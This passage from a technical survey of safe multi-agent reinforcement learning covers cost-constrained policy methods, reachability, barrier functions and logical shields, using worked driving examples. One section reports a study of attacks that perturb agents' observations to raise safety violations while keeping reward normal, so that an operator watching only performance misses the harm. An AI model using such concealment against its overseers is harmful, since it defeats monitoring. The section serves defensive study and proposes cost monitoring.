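where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of states, $|A|$ and $|B|$ the numbers of actions and $L$ the number of steps. With ten states and two actions each and ten steps, this is $400\sqrt T$ without constants and logarithms. The average overrun is then at most 1 after 160,000 episodes, on a scale where the two players' costs add up to at most 20 per episode. Below 400 episodes, the bound says nothing. Violation here also allows cancellation, so cheap episodes can make up for expensive ones.

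The assumptions exclude many of the ways rivals can harm each other. In the corridor, one robot can block the other, so their transitions aren't independent. A collision at the merge requires both drivers, so its probability is the product $pq$, not a sum of separate costs. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization* therefore applies to agents that share a resource, not to agents that injure each other. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) has no safety limits but still assumes independent transitions.

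Rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but costs must come from a fixed distribution. The paper cites a 2009 result showing that if an adversary can also change the constraints, no algorithm can make both regret and violation grow more slowly than $T$, even when the opponent's policy is fixed. A rival who can choose how costly an agent's actions are is close to being such an adversary.

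### What rivals have to agree to

All these guarantees for several agents assume that everyone follows the prescribed procedure.

| Method | The limit during learning | What rivals must do |
|---|---|---|
| Alatur and colleagues | Holds in every round, with high probability if players must learn the transitions | Agree on a safe start, keep still during others' turns and report gains truthfully |
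| Jordan and colleagues | May fail along the way | Run the same algorithm and use the same random draw to select policies |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Holds in every round | Agree on a safe start, keep the barrier and use the same step size |
| *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* | May fail along the way | Respond to the same price |
| *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Bounded only in total, with cancellation | Pay the same price and take part in a joint update |

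A rival can earn more by misreporting its gain or dropping the barrier. In the turn-taking example, each driver could gain 1 by always going. If driver 2 reports a gain of 1.1, it gets the first turn and earns 3.5 instead of 1.25. Under the barrier method, two equal drivers earn about 2.55 each. If driver 2 drops the barrier and always goes, driver 1's barrier makes driver 1 cut back to going 15% of the time, and driver 2 earns 3.7. Until driver 1 has cut back, they collide in up to 45% of merges.

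If players have different limits on the same cost, Jordan and colleagues suggest using the strictest one for everybody. Players would then have to disclose their limits, and those with looser limits would have to accept a tighter one.

Without cooperation, even learning to perform well has limits. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) recounts a proof that, in Markov games, no algorithm can in general keep regret growing more slowly than $T$ against arbitrary opponents. If all players use the same algorithm, regret can still be low relative to a narrower class of policies.

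An agent can still stay within its limit by ignoring what it has learned about its rivals. Driver 1 would then go only 20% of the time, however often it has seen driver 2 yield. If driver 2 goes half the time, driver 1 earns 2.2 instead of 2.4, but the collision rate stays within the limit even if driver 2 changes its behaviour without warning.

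## Deep reinforcement learning with cost limits

A walking robot's state may take more than a hundred numbers to describe at each step, so no table could list every state. Its policy is usually a neural network that takes these numbers as input and gives a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time, using estimates from recorded experience. The algorithm therefore has to enforce a cost limit using approximate policies and approximate costs.

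*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) proposed two methods for this setting that are still the usual baselines. MACPO extends the single-agent method of *Constrained Policy Optimization* to several agents, while MAPPO-Lagrangian uses Lagrange multipliers to penalize violations of the cost limits. In both, the agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. An agent's cost at each step depends on the state and its own action. Other agents can affect that cost only by changing later states, as when a car runs a red light and causes a jam that endangers somebody else.

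### One update of MACPO

1. The agents act under their current policies and record what happens. From these records, neural networks estimate each action's advantage, which is how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's average in the same state.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent looks for the new policy with the largest estimated gain in reward. This policy must keep the agent's estimated cost within its limit. It must also lie in a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the old policy where the estimates are still reliable.
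4. Each later agent does the same, and its estimate of the reward takes account of the changes that earlier agents have just made.
5. Once every agent has had its turn, they collect new data and start again.

The small steps matter because each agent's cost also depends on the others' changes. If the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, Gu and colleagues prove that

$$C_i(\pi') \le C_i(\pi) + \Delta_i(\pi_i') + \nu \sum_{h} D(\pi_h, \pi_h').$$

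Here $\Delta_i$ is the estimated effect of agent $i$'s policy change while the others keep their old policies. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, taken in the state where it is largest. The last term is an allowance for everything the estimate leaves out, including the other agents' changes. In the exact algorithm, agents that have already changed their policies use up part of this allowance, and each trust region is small enough to keep the other agents within their cost limits.

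These allowances make the exact algorithm extremely slow. The factor $\nu$ is $4\gamma A/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $A$ is the largest cost advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A = 1$, it is 39,600. If an agent's cost is 1 below its limit, the agents' divergences can add up to at most about 0.000025. Even an agent that used all of this could raise the probability of an action from 50% to only about 50.4%.

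The practical version therefore drops the allowances, limits the average divergence over the sampled states, and replaces reward and cost with linear approximations. Each agent's cost constraint covers only its own policy change, so only the limit on step size keeps one agent from pushing another over its cost limit.

At the merge, suppose both drivers go 45% of the time and collide in 20% of merges, and the limit is 25%. If the other driver's policy stayed the same, either driver could go 56% of the time without exceeding the limit. If both did so, they would collide in 31% of merges. If each driver can instead change its probability by at most three percentage points per update, both go 48% of the time after one update and collide in 23% of merges. After the next update, they go 51% of the time and collide in 26% of merges, which exceeds the limit by one percentage point instead of six.

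### Which guarantee survives

Gu and colleagues prove that the exact algorithm never lowers the reward from one update to the next and that every joint policy it produces meets all the limits. The second property requires a safe starting policy, but their experiments start from unsafe ones.

Neither property strictly holds in the neural version. An appendix to *SafeDiSTL* attributes this to sampling error, the local approximations and the limited search for a step size. The agent can only correct the problem afterwards. When no step within the trust region appears to meet the limit, it takes a recovery step that only reduces its cost. According to *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues), recovery steps are frequent and waste data. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan,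 2024) adds that even the exact algorithm has no proof of convergence.

### Simpler updates with prices

MACPO needs the curvature of the divergence, a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters. MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids this by subtracting the cost advantage from the reward advantage, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier that the primal-dual loop updates. Instead of using an explicit trust region, it stops rewarding changes to an action's probability beyond a set ratio. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as faster and easier to implement than MACPO, but unable to guarantee hard constraints.

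The Lagrange multiplier may hardly change in practice. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) found in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the official code updates it with a step size of $10^{-7}$. Even if the cost were 10 above the limit in each of 10,000 updates, the multiplier would rise by only 0.01. Its starting value then determines most of the behaviour, so the method is close to a fixed penalty and has the same problems.

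Zhao and colleagues' method, MAFOCOPS, also uses a price but first works out the ideal new policy without the neural network. In each state, this policy is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_R(a) - \lambda A_C(a)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the reward and cost advantages, $\lambda$ is the price and $\tau$ controls how far the policy moves. The network then learns to imitate the ideal policy. Take the lone driver who faces somebody going half the time, and suppose it currently goes half the time too. Going has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.25, and yielding has the opposite values. With $\tau = 1$, the ideal policy goes 73% of the time at a price of 0, 50% at a price of 2 and 38% at a price of 3. Zhao and colleagues derive an approximate bound on the worst violation of the ideal policy, but the network only approximates that policy.

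### How well these methods do

Gu and colleagues tested their two methods on simulated robots whose body parts belong to different agents, with walls to avoid, and on a pair of robot arms fitting a peg into a hole. Both methods started from unsafe policies and soon brought the cost close to zero, while three methods trained without cost limits kept exceeding them. Neither method earned a higher reward than the best of those three on any task. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAFOCOPS all met their limits on the simulated walking robots, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward.

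Results are much worse when the agents share a single physical constraint. In one of *SafeDiSTL*'s tasks, three agents push a load around an obstacle to a goal. The table gives the share of test episodes, averaged over six training runs.

| Method | Load reaches the goal | Load never touches the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no safety limit | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
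| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| *SafeDiSTL* | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian made fewer than half as many successful deliveries as training without a limit, and no more safe ones. With three obstacles, no method delivered the load safely in more than 3.5% of episodes. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but MACPO also did poorly in Li and Azizan's tests, where it struggled to learn a policy that avoided violations even on the simplest robot.

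*SafeDiSTL* attributes the difficulty to penalizing every agent equally for a shared violation. If the load is about to hit an obstacle, one agent may need to push sideways while the others keep pushing forward. An equal penalty discourages all three, so they can get stuck. *SafeDiSTL* instead uses a simulator to calculate how strongly each agent's action influenced the violation, and divides the cost in proportion. The calculation ignores the direction of the influence, so an action that helped to avoid the obstacle can receive as large a share as one that steered towards it. With competing drivers, this rule could penalize the one who brakes as much as the one who cuts in.

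### From average cost to zero violations

The natural limit for collisions is often zero. Costs are never negative, so the measured cost can never fall below that limit, and the Lagrange multiplier, which scales the safety part of every update, can rise but never fall. A network that still explores will occasionally cause a violation, and each one raises the multiplier permanently. The updates therefore grow until training becomes unstable.

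Zhang and colleagues' method, Def-MARL, replaces the price with a performance target. Let $L(\pi)$ be the agents' total loss on the task, such as time or distance from the goal, so that lower is better. Let $h(\pi)$ be the worst violation by any agent at any time, with values of zero or below meaning that nobody ever breaks a constraint. The epigraph form of the problem is

$$\min_{z}\; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\pi}\,\max\{h(\pi),\; L(\pi) - z\} \le 0.$$

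The target $z$ is an upper limit on the loss. For each target, training searches for the policy that comes closest to meeting both the target and the safety constraint. The best safe policy is the one found for the smallest target that the agents can meet safely.

Suppose a team has three policies. The fast one has a loss of 2 but enters the danger zone, with $h = 1$. The medium one has a loss of 5 and $h = -0.5$, and the slow one has a loss of 9 and $h = -2$. The table gives $\max\{h, L - z\}$ for each policy.

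| Target $z$ | Fast | Medium | Slow | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | Fast, but the value is above 0, so the target is impossible |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Medium, which just meets the target |
| 12 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | Slow, which is the safest |

The smallest possible target is 5, which selects the medium policy. The target is only subtracted from the loss, so a large value doesn't enlarge the updates.

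During training, the policy network receives the target $z$ as an extra input and is trained on many random values of it. When the agents are deployed, each one searches for the smallest target that its own network predicts to be safe. In theory, the agents should then share their targets and all adopt the largest. In the experiments, skipping this exchange made little difference.

The predictions contain errors, so Zhang and colleagues add a safety buffer. In a task where three agents form a line, 93.4% of agents stayed safe for a whole run without the buffer. The largest buffer raised this to 100%, but it also raised the task loss from 0.102 to 0.127.

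Experiments on eight simulated tasks compared Def-MARL with fixed penalties and with MAPPO-Lagrangian. Low penalties and low initial Lagrange multipliers gave good performance but frequent violations. High values made the agents safe but hurt performance, and in a corridor task the agents ignored their goals. Def-MARL used the same settings on every task and was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives, with a much lower loss. In the six tasks with moving particles, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for a whole run. With three agents, up to about 6% of runs could therefore contain a violation. A policy trained with eight agents kept 99.5% of agents safe in a group of 512, which leaves two or three unsafe agents per run.

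The team also flew three small drones through a narrow corridor from 16 starting positions. Def-MARL succeeded every time. A conventional planner in which each drone predicted the others' paths succeeded in 62.5% of runs, and a central planner failed every time because it tended to send only the drone nearest the goals.

### Learning where safety is possible

A car heading for a wall at full speed may be unable to stop long before it hits anything. In such states no policy can satisfy the constraint, and an algorithm that goes on looking for a safe one there may disrupt the rest of its training. Li and Azizan's method, MADAC, therefore learns which states are still recoverable. If $g(x)$ is the safety margin in state $x$, negative when a constraint fails, the safety value of a joint policy is

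$$V_{\text{safe}}(x) = \min_{t \ge 0}\; \gamma^{t+1} g(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state after $t$ steps from $x$. Discounting shrinks the margins but doesn't change their signs, so a value of at least zero means that the agents never break a constraint from $x$ onwards. The states with such values form a controlled invariant set.

Each agent learns two policies. Its safety policy is trained to raise the safety value, without regard to reward. Inside the set, its task policy is trained to earn reward, but may choose only actions after which the safety policies could still keep every agent safe. Outside the set, the task policy copies the safety policy.

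The agents improve one at a time, which greatly reduces computation. Four agents with ten actions each have 10,000 joint actions in every state but only 40 individual ones. However, the agents may miss some recoverable states. If two robots carrying a tray are both steering right towards a wall, turning left together would save the tray, but neither robot can save it by turning left alone. Li and Azizan prove that the exact scheme converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium in this restricted sense. Their proof requires predictable dynamics and a shared reward. The neural version can't list all safe actions, so it returns to using a Lagrange multiplier.

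MADAC was tested on three simulated robots, with control of each robot divided between agents in two ways. The tests limited speed, posture and, for one robot, contact with walls. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. It also had fewer violations than either on the two harder robots, and about as few as MAPPO-Lagrangian on the easiest. Part of the gain in reward may come from HASAC, the learning algorithm MADAC builds on, which reuses old data and has no safety limits. On the four-legged robot, MADAC earned about as much reward as HASAC and far more than HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO-Lagrangian that also has no safety limits.

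A controlled invariant set also assumes that every agent helps keep the group safe. If one of the robots carrying the tray tried to drop it, many states in the set would no longer be recoverable.

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* takes the guarantee out of the neural network.

In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), learned policies direct a lower-level controller that keeps each agent within its constraints. The proof assumes that each agent's safe region is not empty and that the agent starts close enough to it.

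### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the standard tests divide one robot among several agents. In a typical task, two agents each control three joints of a running robot and share a reward for its speed. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* page describes a widely used collection of tests that includes speed limits for such robots, limits on finger joints for robot hands, and a warehouse task with different types of robot. The joint limits matter because a policy that works in simulation can damage a real hand by driving it too hard.

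"Safe" means different things in different results. Zhao and colleagues set their limits for the walking robots at half the cost that ordinary algorithms incurred early in training, which gave limits between 25 and 50. A method can meet such a limit and still cause plenty of harm. Zhang and colleagues count the agents that never break a constraint, while *SafeDiSTL* counts the episodes in which the whole team succeeds without a violation. The same policy could score well on one measure and poorly on another.

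None of these measures involves an opponent. An agent controlling one leg of a robot gains nothing when another leg exceeds its limit, so training never produces a partner that tries to cause a violation. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform against a rival that benefits from its failures.

### Attacks on trained agents

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) simulated an attacker who makes small changes to what some trained agents observe. The attacker has full access to the agents' networks and tries to raise the safety cost without lowering the reward, so that an operator who monitors only performance won't notice the attack.

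The study covers MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and two methods that reuse old data (WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag). In the task below, six agents control robot hands, and the attacker alters the observations of three of the agents. The column for random errors gives the cost when the changes are random noise.

| Method | Reward, normal | Reward, attacked | Cost, normal | Cost, random errors | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
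| MACPO | 526 | 538 | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 619 | 627 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 633 | 635 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 | 552 | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 |

The attack raised the cost for every method, and average rewards went up slightly. This is plausible because violating a binding safety limit can increase the reward. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, however, random errors did as much damage as the planned attack, so these methods are sensitive to faulty observations in general. Random errors also reduced the reward, so planning the attack mainly helped to hide the harm. For MAPPO-Lagrangian, random errors caused no violations, so a test with random errors alone would have missed its vulnerability to the planned attack.

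Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the added cost that grows with the square of the number of affected agents. In the experiments, the added cost grew more slowly. For MACPO, the attack added about 40 units with one affected agent and 64 with three, whereas growth with the square would have given 360. Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety rules can make agents easier to attack, because agents that coordinate to stay within shared limits become more predictable. The experiments can't settle this because all four methods tested have safety limits.

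The results support monitoring safety costs separately from reward. Zhu and colleagues propose two defences, neither of which they tested. The first compares the cost that an agent's network predicts with the cost that occurs, and raises an alarm when cost climbs while reward stays normal. The second trains agents with altered observations, which has helped single agents.

A competitor can change what another agent observes through its own movements, even though it rarely has access to that agent's sensors or networks. It also does not need to keep the other agent's reward high.

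## Staying safe against the worst opponent

A designer can assume the worst about a rival instead of estimating what it will do. Worst-case methods treat safety as a separate zero-sum game in which the agent tries to avoid failure forever and the opponent tries to cause it, regardless of what either earns from the task. An agent that can win this game stays safe against every opponent within the assumed limits.

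### The safety game

As before, $F$ is the set of failure states, such as those where two cars overlap. The safety margin $g(s)$ is negative inside $F$ and zero or more outside it. For two cars in one lane, the margin can be the gap between them. If the agent takes action $a$ and the opponent takes action $b$, the next state is $f(s,a,b)$.

The safety value $V(s)$ is the largest margin that the agent can be sure of keeping for ever, starting from $s$. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the equation that it satisfies:

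$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_{a}\min_{b} V\big(f(s,a,b)\big)\Big\}.$$

The safe set consists of the states with $V(s) \ge 0$. Engineers call the approach Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability, after the continuous-time form of this equation.

To solve the equation, a program starts with $V_0 = g$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, the value is the worst margin within the next $k$ steps. Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s. The follower can brake at 5 m/s² and the leader at up to 8 m/s². With one-second steps, the values in metres are as follows.

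| Steps looked ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gap of 12 m | 12 | 10.5 | 6 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Starting gap of 15 m | 15 | 13.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 0 |

A check that looked only two seconds ahead would pass the 12 m gap, although the follower can no longer avoid a crash if the leader brakes hard. After four steps both cars stand still and the values stop changing. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) notes that the set of unsafe states typically stops growing, as it does here, so a finite computation can cover the entire future.

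The computation needs a table of states. For the two cars, the table has 125,000 entries if the gap and the two speeds can each take 50 values. With 50 values for each of the 36 numbers that describe a walking robot, it would have about $10^{61}$.

In the equation, the agent commits to its action first and the opponent replies after seeing it. Suppose a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors, and a rival can block either. If the robot commits first, the rival blocks that door, so the room is unsafe. If the rival commits first, the robot takes the other door. If they move at the same time, a random choice gets the robot out half the time, so its escape isn't guaranteed. Moving first is the hardest case for the agent, so a state that is safe when the agent moves first is also safe under the other two orders. The continuous-time version gives the opponent the same advantage by letting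 it react to the agent's current action, but not to future ones.

### What a safe gap costs

A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at rate $a$ stops in $v^2/(2a)$ metres. The follower therefore needs 40 m to stop and the leader 25 m, so the smallest safe gap is 15 m. If the follower takes half a second to react, it travels another 10 m before braking, and the smallest safe gap grows to 25 m.

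A controller that computes instantly but decides only every half second needs the same extra 10 m. It may commit to holding its speed just as the leader brakes, so holding is safe only with a gap of at least 25 m. If it could see the leader's choice before making its own, it could hold its speed with a gap of 15 m and brake only when the leader did.

The follower gives up performance by keeping the gap. If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the safe gap, the number of cars a lane can carry at 20 m/s depends heavily on what each driver assumes about the car in front.

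| Leader's hardest braking | Follower's delay | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | None | 15 m | 3,600 |
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 25 m | 2,400 |
| 6 m/s² | None | 6.7 m | 6,170 |
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 16.7 m | 3,320 |

When there is no delay, assuming that the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² cuts the required gap by more than half. But if the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it about two seconds later, at a relative speed of 6.3 m/s. The limit assumed for a rival should come from something it cannot change, such as the grip of its tyres. How hard it has braked in the past is a poor guide, since it may have had no reason to brake harder.

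The guarantee also applies only to agents that start inside the safe set. If another car pulls in 8 m ahead at the same speed, the following car is immediately outside the set, no matter how carefully it has been driving.

### Barrier functions

A safety filter applies these results to an agent whose main policy pursues some other goal. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. The simplest filter, a switch, passes the action if the worst possible next state is still in the safe set, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest safety value. The switch interferes as rarely as possible, but when it does, the car goes from cruising to full braking in one step.

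A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. It is a function $h(s)$ that is negative throughout the failure set and, wherever $h(s) \ge 0$, satisfies

$$\max_{a}\min_{b}\ \dot h(s,a,b) \ \ge\ -\kappa\,h(s),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\kappa$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The smaller the remaining margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never becomes negative. Among the actions that meet this condition against the worst opponent, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

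For the two cars, a suitable $h$ is the gap that would remain after both had braked to a stop:

$$h = D + \frac{v_L^2}{16} - \frac{v_F^2}{10},$$

where $D$ is the current gap and $v_L$ and $v_F$ are the speeds of the leader and the follower. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower accelerates at $a$, then $h$ changes at the rate $-v_F(1 + a/5)$. The filter therefore allows only

$$a \le 5\Big(\frac{\kappa h}{v_F} - 1\Big).$$

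With both cars at 20 m/s and $\kappa = 1$, the follower has to brake at 5 m/s² when the gap is 15 m and at 2.5 m/s² or more when it is 25 m. It may hold its speed once the gap is at least 35 m. With $\kappa = 4$ it may hold its speed from 20 m, but it then has to brake more abruptly when the gap closes, so driving smoothly requires a larger gap than safety alone does.

The designer needs equations of motion for both cars and a limit on the leader's braking. If the agent's action enters the equations linearly, finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Choosing $h$ takes more thought, because if $h$ were just the gap, braking would affect it only indirectly, through the follower's speed. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, handle such cases with high-order barrier functions, which also limit how the rate of change of $h$ may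 change.

The guarantee fails if the equations are wrong. On a wet road where the follower can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, and a 15 m gap is 10 m too short. The guarantee can also fail because no permitted action exists. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that several safety requirements may conflict when motors and brakes have limits, so the filter works in only part of the state space.

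Agents that set their velocity directly can usually satisfy every constraint by stopping, but agents that control only their acceleration may be unable to satisfy them all. For these agents, *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) lets the filter violate a constraint, with a large penalty for doing so. The violation is then at most the constraint's Lagrange multiplier divided by 10,000. This bound is tiny in ordinary conditions, but the multiplier grows when the constraint cannot be satisfied. For example, a car that needs to brake at 7 m/s² but can manage only 5 will violate the constraint however large the penalty is.

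### Shields computed from a logical rule

A shield enforces a rule written in logic instead of keeping a numerical margin above zero. Temporal logic can express rules about the order of events, for example that a robot may not enter a doorway until another robot is holding the door. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build on a standard construction:

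1. The designer writes the rule as a formula.
2. A program turns the formula into a monitor, a small machine that enters a bad state as soon as events have broken the rule beyond repair.
3. The program combines the monitor with a finite model of the environment, so that each combined state records both the situation and the monitor's state.
4. It deletes the bad states, then every state from which no action is certain to avoid a deleted one. It repeats this until no more states drop out.

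Step 4 uses the same recursion as the safety game, but with the values "safe" and "unsafe" instead of a margin. During training and use, the shield lets the agent choose only actions that cannot lead out of the remaining states.

The construction requires the set of possible next states but not how likely each one is, so it suits a rival whose choices have no known probabilities. However, the model must be finite, so a designer has to divide a continuous road into cells. The model must also include every move the rival could make. The guarantee no longer holds if the rival makes a move that the model omits or if a sensor reports a closed door as open.

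### Critics trained against an adversary

For systems too large to tabulate and without usable equations, a neural network can learn the safety value from a simulator. Oh and colleagues train two policies against each other, one that tries to keep the agent safe and one that tries to make it fail. A third network, the critic, learns

$$Q(s,a,b) = \min\big\{g(s),\ V(f(s,a,b))\big\},$$

the margin that the agent can still guarantee after a given pair of actions. The filter then searches for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

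$$\min_{b} Q(s,a,b) \ \ge\ \beta\big(V(s)\big).$$

With $\beta(V) = 0.9V$, for example, the agent may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step. Inside the safe set, some action always meets this condition, because the safest action preserves the whole margin. The filter intervenes gradually, like a barrier function, and keeps the full safe set of the safety game. It requires a simulator and a limit on the opponent's actions, but no equations of motion.

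Oh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk forward while a trained adversary disturbed it. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% with this filter, 38% with a switch-type filter and 16% with no filter. Both filters would have kept it safe every time if the safety values had been exact, so the difference probably comes from errors in the learned values. These errors do the most harm when a filter waits until the edge of the safe set to intervene. Even with no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

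Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, built such a filter for four-legged robots that compete to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot fails if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If two robots collide, the one that was closing in faster is considered to have caused it. A robot's safety margin is the smaller of two numbers, one for its own balance and position and one for its distance from the opponent.

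A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. An action counts as safe here only if the robot is certain to stay in its safe set whatever the opponent does. The learned filter approximates a perfect one. It takes a fixed number of steps towards the nearest action that the critic accepts, and if it finds none, it uses the safety policy.

Robots trained with the filter avoided violations in 90% of simulated games. Against a human opponent, they avoided violations in eight of ten trials as attackers and nine of ten as defenders. These rates are far below what a perfect filter would achieve. The critic can be wrong about unfamiliar situations, and the training adversary finds only some of the attacks a person might try.

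A simulator may not exist either. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets the safety game inside a world model, a neural network trained to predict what happens next. The adversary can distort the predictions within limits calibrated from data. Such limits are reasonable for wind or uneven ground, but a rival can deliberately do things that never appeared in the data.

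### Two safe pairs can make an unsafe trio

With more than two agents, the usual approach is to compute a safe set for each pair and have every agent try to keep all of its pairs within their safe sets. This can fail even if every pairwise calculation is exact.

Suppose a third car drives 2 m behind the follower, which is now the middle car, and can brake at no more than 4 m/s². The leader, 15 m ahead of the middle car, makes an emergency stop. The middle car has to stop within 40 m to avoid hitting the leader. But the rear car needs 50 m to stop, so the middle car has to take at least 48 m to avoid being hit from behind. It can't avoid both collisions, yet each pair passes its own test, because the middle car can avoid the leader by braking hard and the rear two cars can avoid each other if the middle one brakes gently.

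*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air. In its example, three aircraft start inside all of their pairwise safe sets and all try to avoid each other, yet they still come too close. Researchers call a region of such starting states a leaky corner.

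Computing one safe set for all three aircraft would solve the problem, but the computation grows too fast as aircraft are added. Five numbers describe the relative state of two air taxis, and Choi and colleagues solved that case in under an hour on one graphics card. Three air taxis need nine numbers, so with 50 values for each number, the table grows from about 300 million entries to about 2 quadrillion. Finding the leaky corners without this computation is an open problem.

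### Keeping all but one neighbour at a distance

Choi and colleagues try to keep agents from entering leaky corners. They compute two safe sets for each pair of agents. The cooperative set contains the states from which the pair can avoid a collision if both agents try to, and the worst-case set contains those from which one agent can avoid it whatever the other does. A pair that is in the cooperative set but outside the worst-case set is in a zone where it is safe only if both agents help. An agent can avoid conflicting demands if it shares that zone with at most one neighbour, because it can then coordinate with that neighbour while all the others keep clear of both.

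The worst-case set gives a simple conflict distance. It is 1 m for small drones that must stay 0.5 m apart, and 1,400 m for air taxis that must stay about 670 m apart. During training, an agent receives a penalty when more than one neighbour is within this distance and approaching. In use, a barrier-function filter handles only the most urgent neighbour.

In a simulation with eight drones, every drone reached its goal and none came too close to another. Under two earlier methods, drones were too close in about 9% of the recorded data. Training for all three methods used only four drones. In the air-taxi simulations, Choi and colleagues ran 25 episodes of aircraft merging into one corridor and 25 of aircraft crossing at an intersection. They again measured the share of recorded data in which aircraft were too close.

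| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and crowding penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both cases. It also more than halved the violations at the merge, but at the crossing it was no safer than training without protection. Violations remain because the formal guarantee covers only one pair of aircraft at a time, so two neighbours avoiding the same aircraft may still get in each other's way.

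Choi and colleagues assume that all agents cooperate on safety, even if they are selfish about everything else. Each agent in a pair solves the same problem, finding the smallest change to both proposed actions that keeps the pair safe, and then carries out its own part. Each therefore needs to know the other's planned action, which a competitor may not want to reveal. The pair also has to agree on how much each gives way. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) studies how to divide that responsibility and how to check that a solution exists, including for constraints that involve three or more agents.

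### Exchanging promises

Shields have a related problem. At the merge, a driver can rule out collisions on its own only by always yielding. Separate shields therefore forbid both drivers from choosing Go, even though one could safely go while the other yields.

Adalat and colleagues recover such outcomes with contracts, which assign each agent an obligation. Together, the obligations must imply the overall safety rule. If driver 2 promises always to yield, driver 1's shield can permit Go. Each agent may rely on the others' promises while they rely on its own. The method avoids circular reasoning by checking the whole contract at once. It keeps a state only if every agent has a list of permitted actions there and every combination of actions from those lists leads to states it also keeps. If it keeps the starting state, the contract is safe, and the agents need no further communication about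 safety while they act.

In one test, two robots stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary shield has to allow for a robot stepping off its plate, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. With a contract, the other two commit to staying on their plates, so the runner can cross.

In three of the six test tasks, including this one, no ordinary set of separate shields could enforce the chosen rule. In the others, agents using contracts earned more reward than those using ordinary shields and approached the results of a central controller. The search for contracts examined up to 12,001 candidates per task and certified at most 390. In one task, which resembles the braking example, two cars follow a leader that the method does not control, and each must avoid hitting the car ahead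 while staying within 20 m of it. The search certified 22 of 12,001 candidates for this task. The model covers every move the leader might make, so only the two followers have to keep promises.

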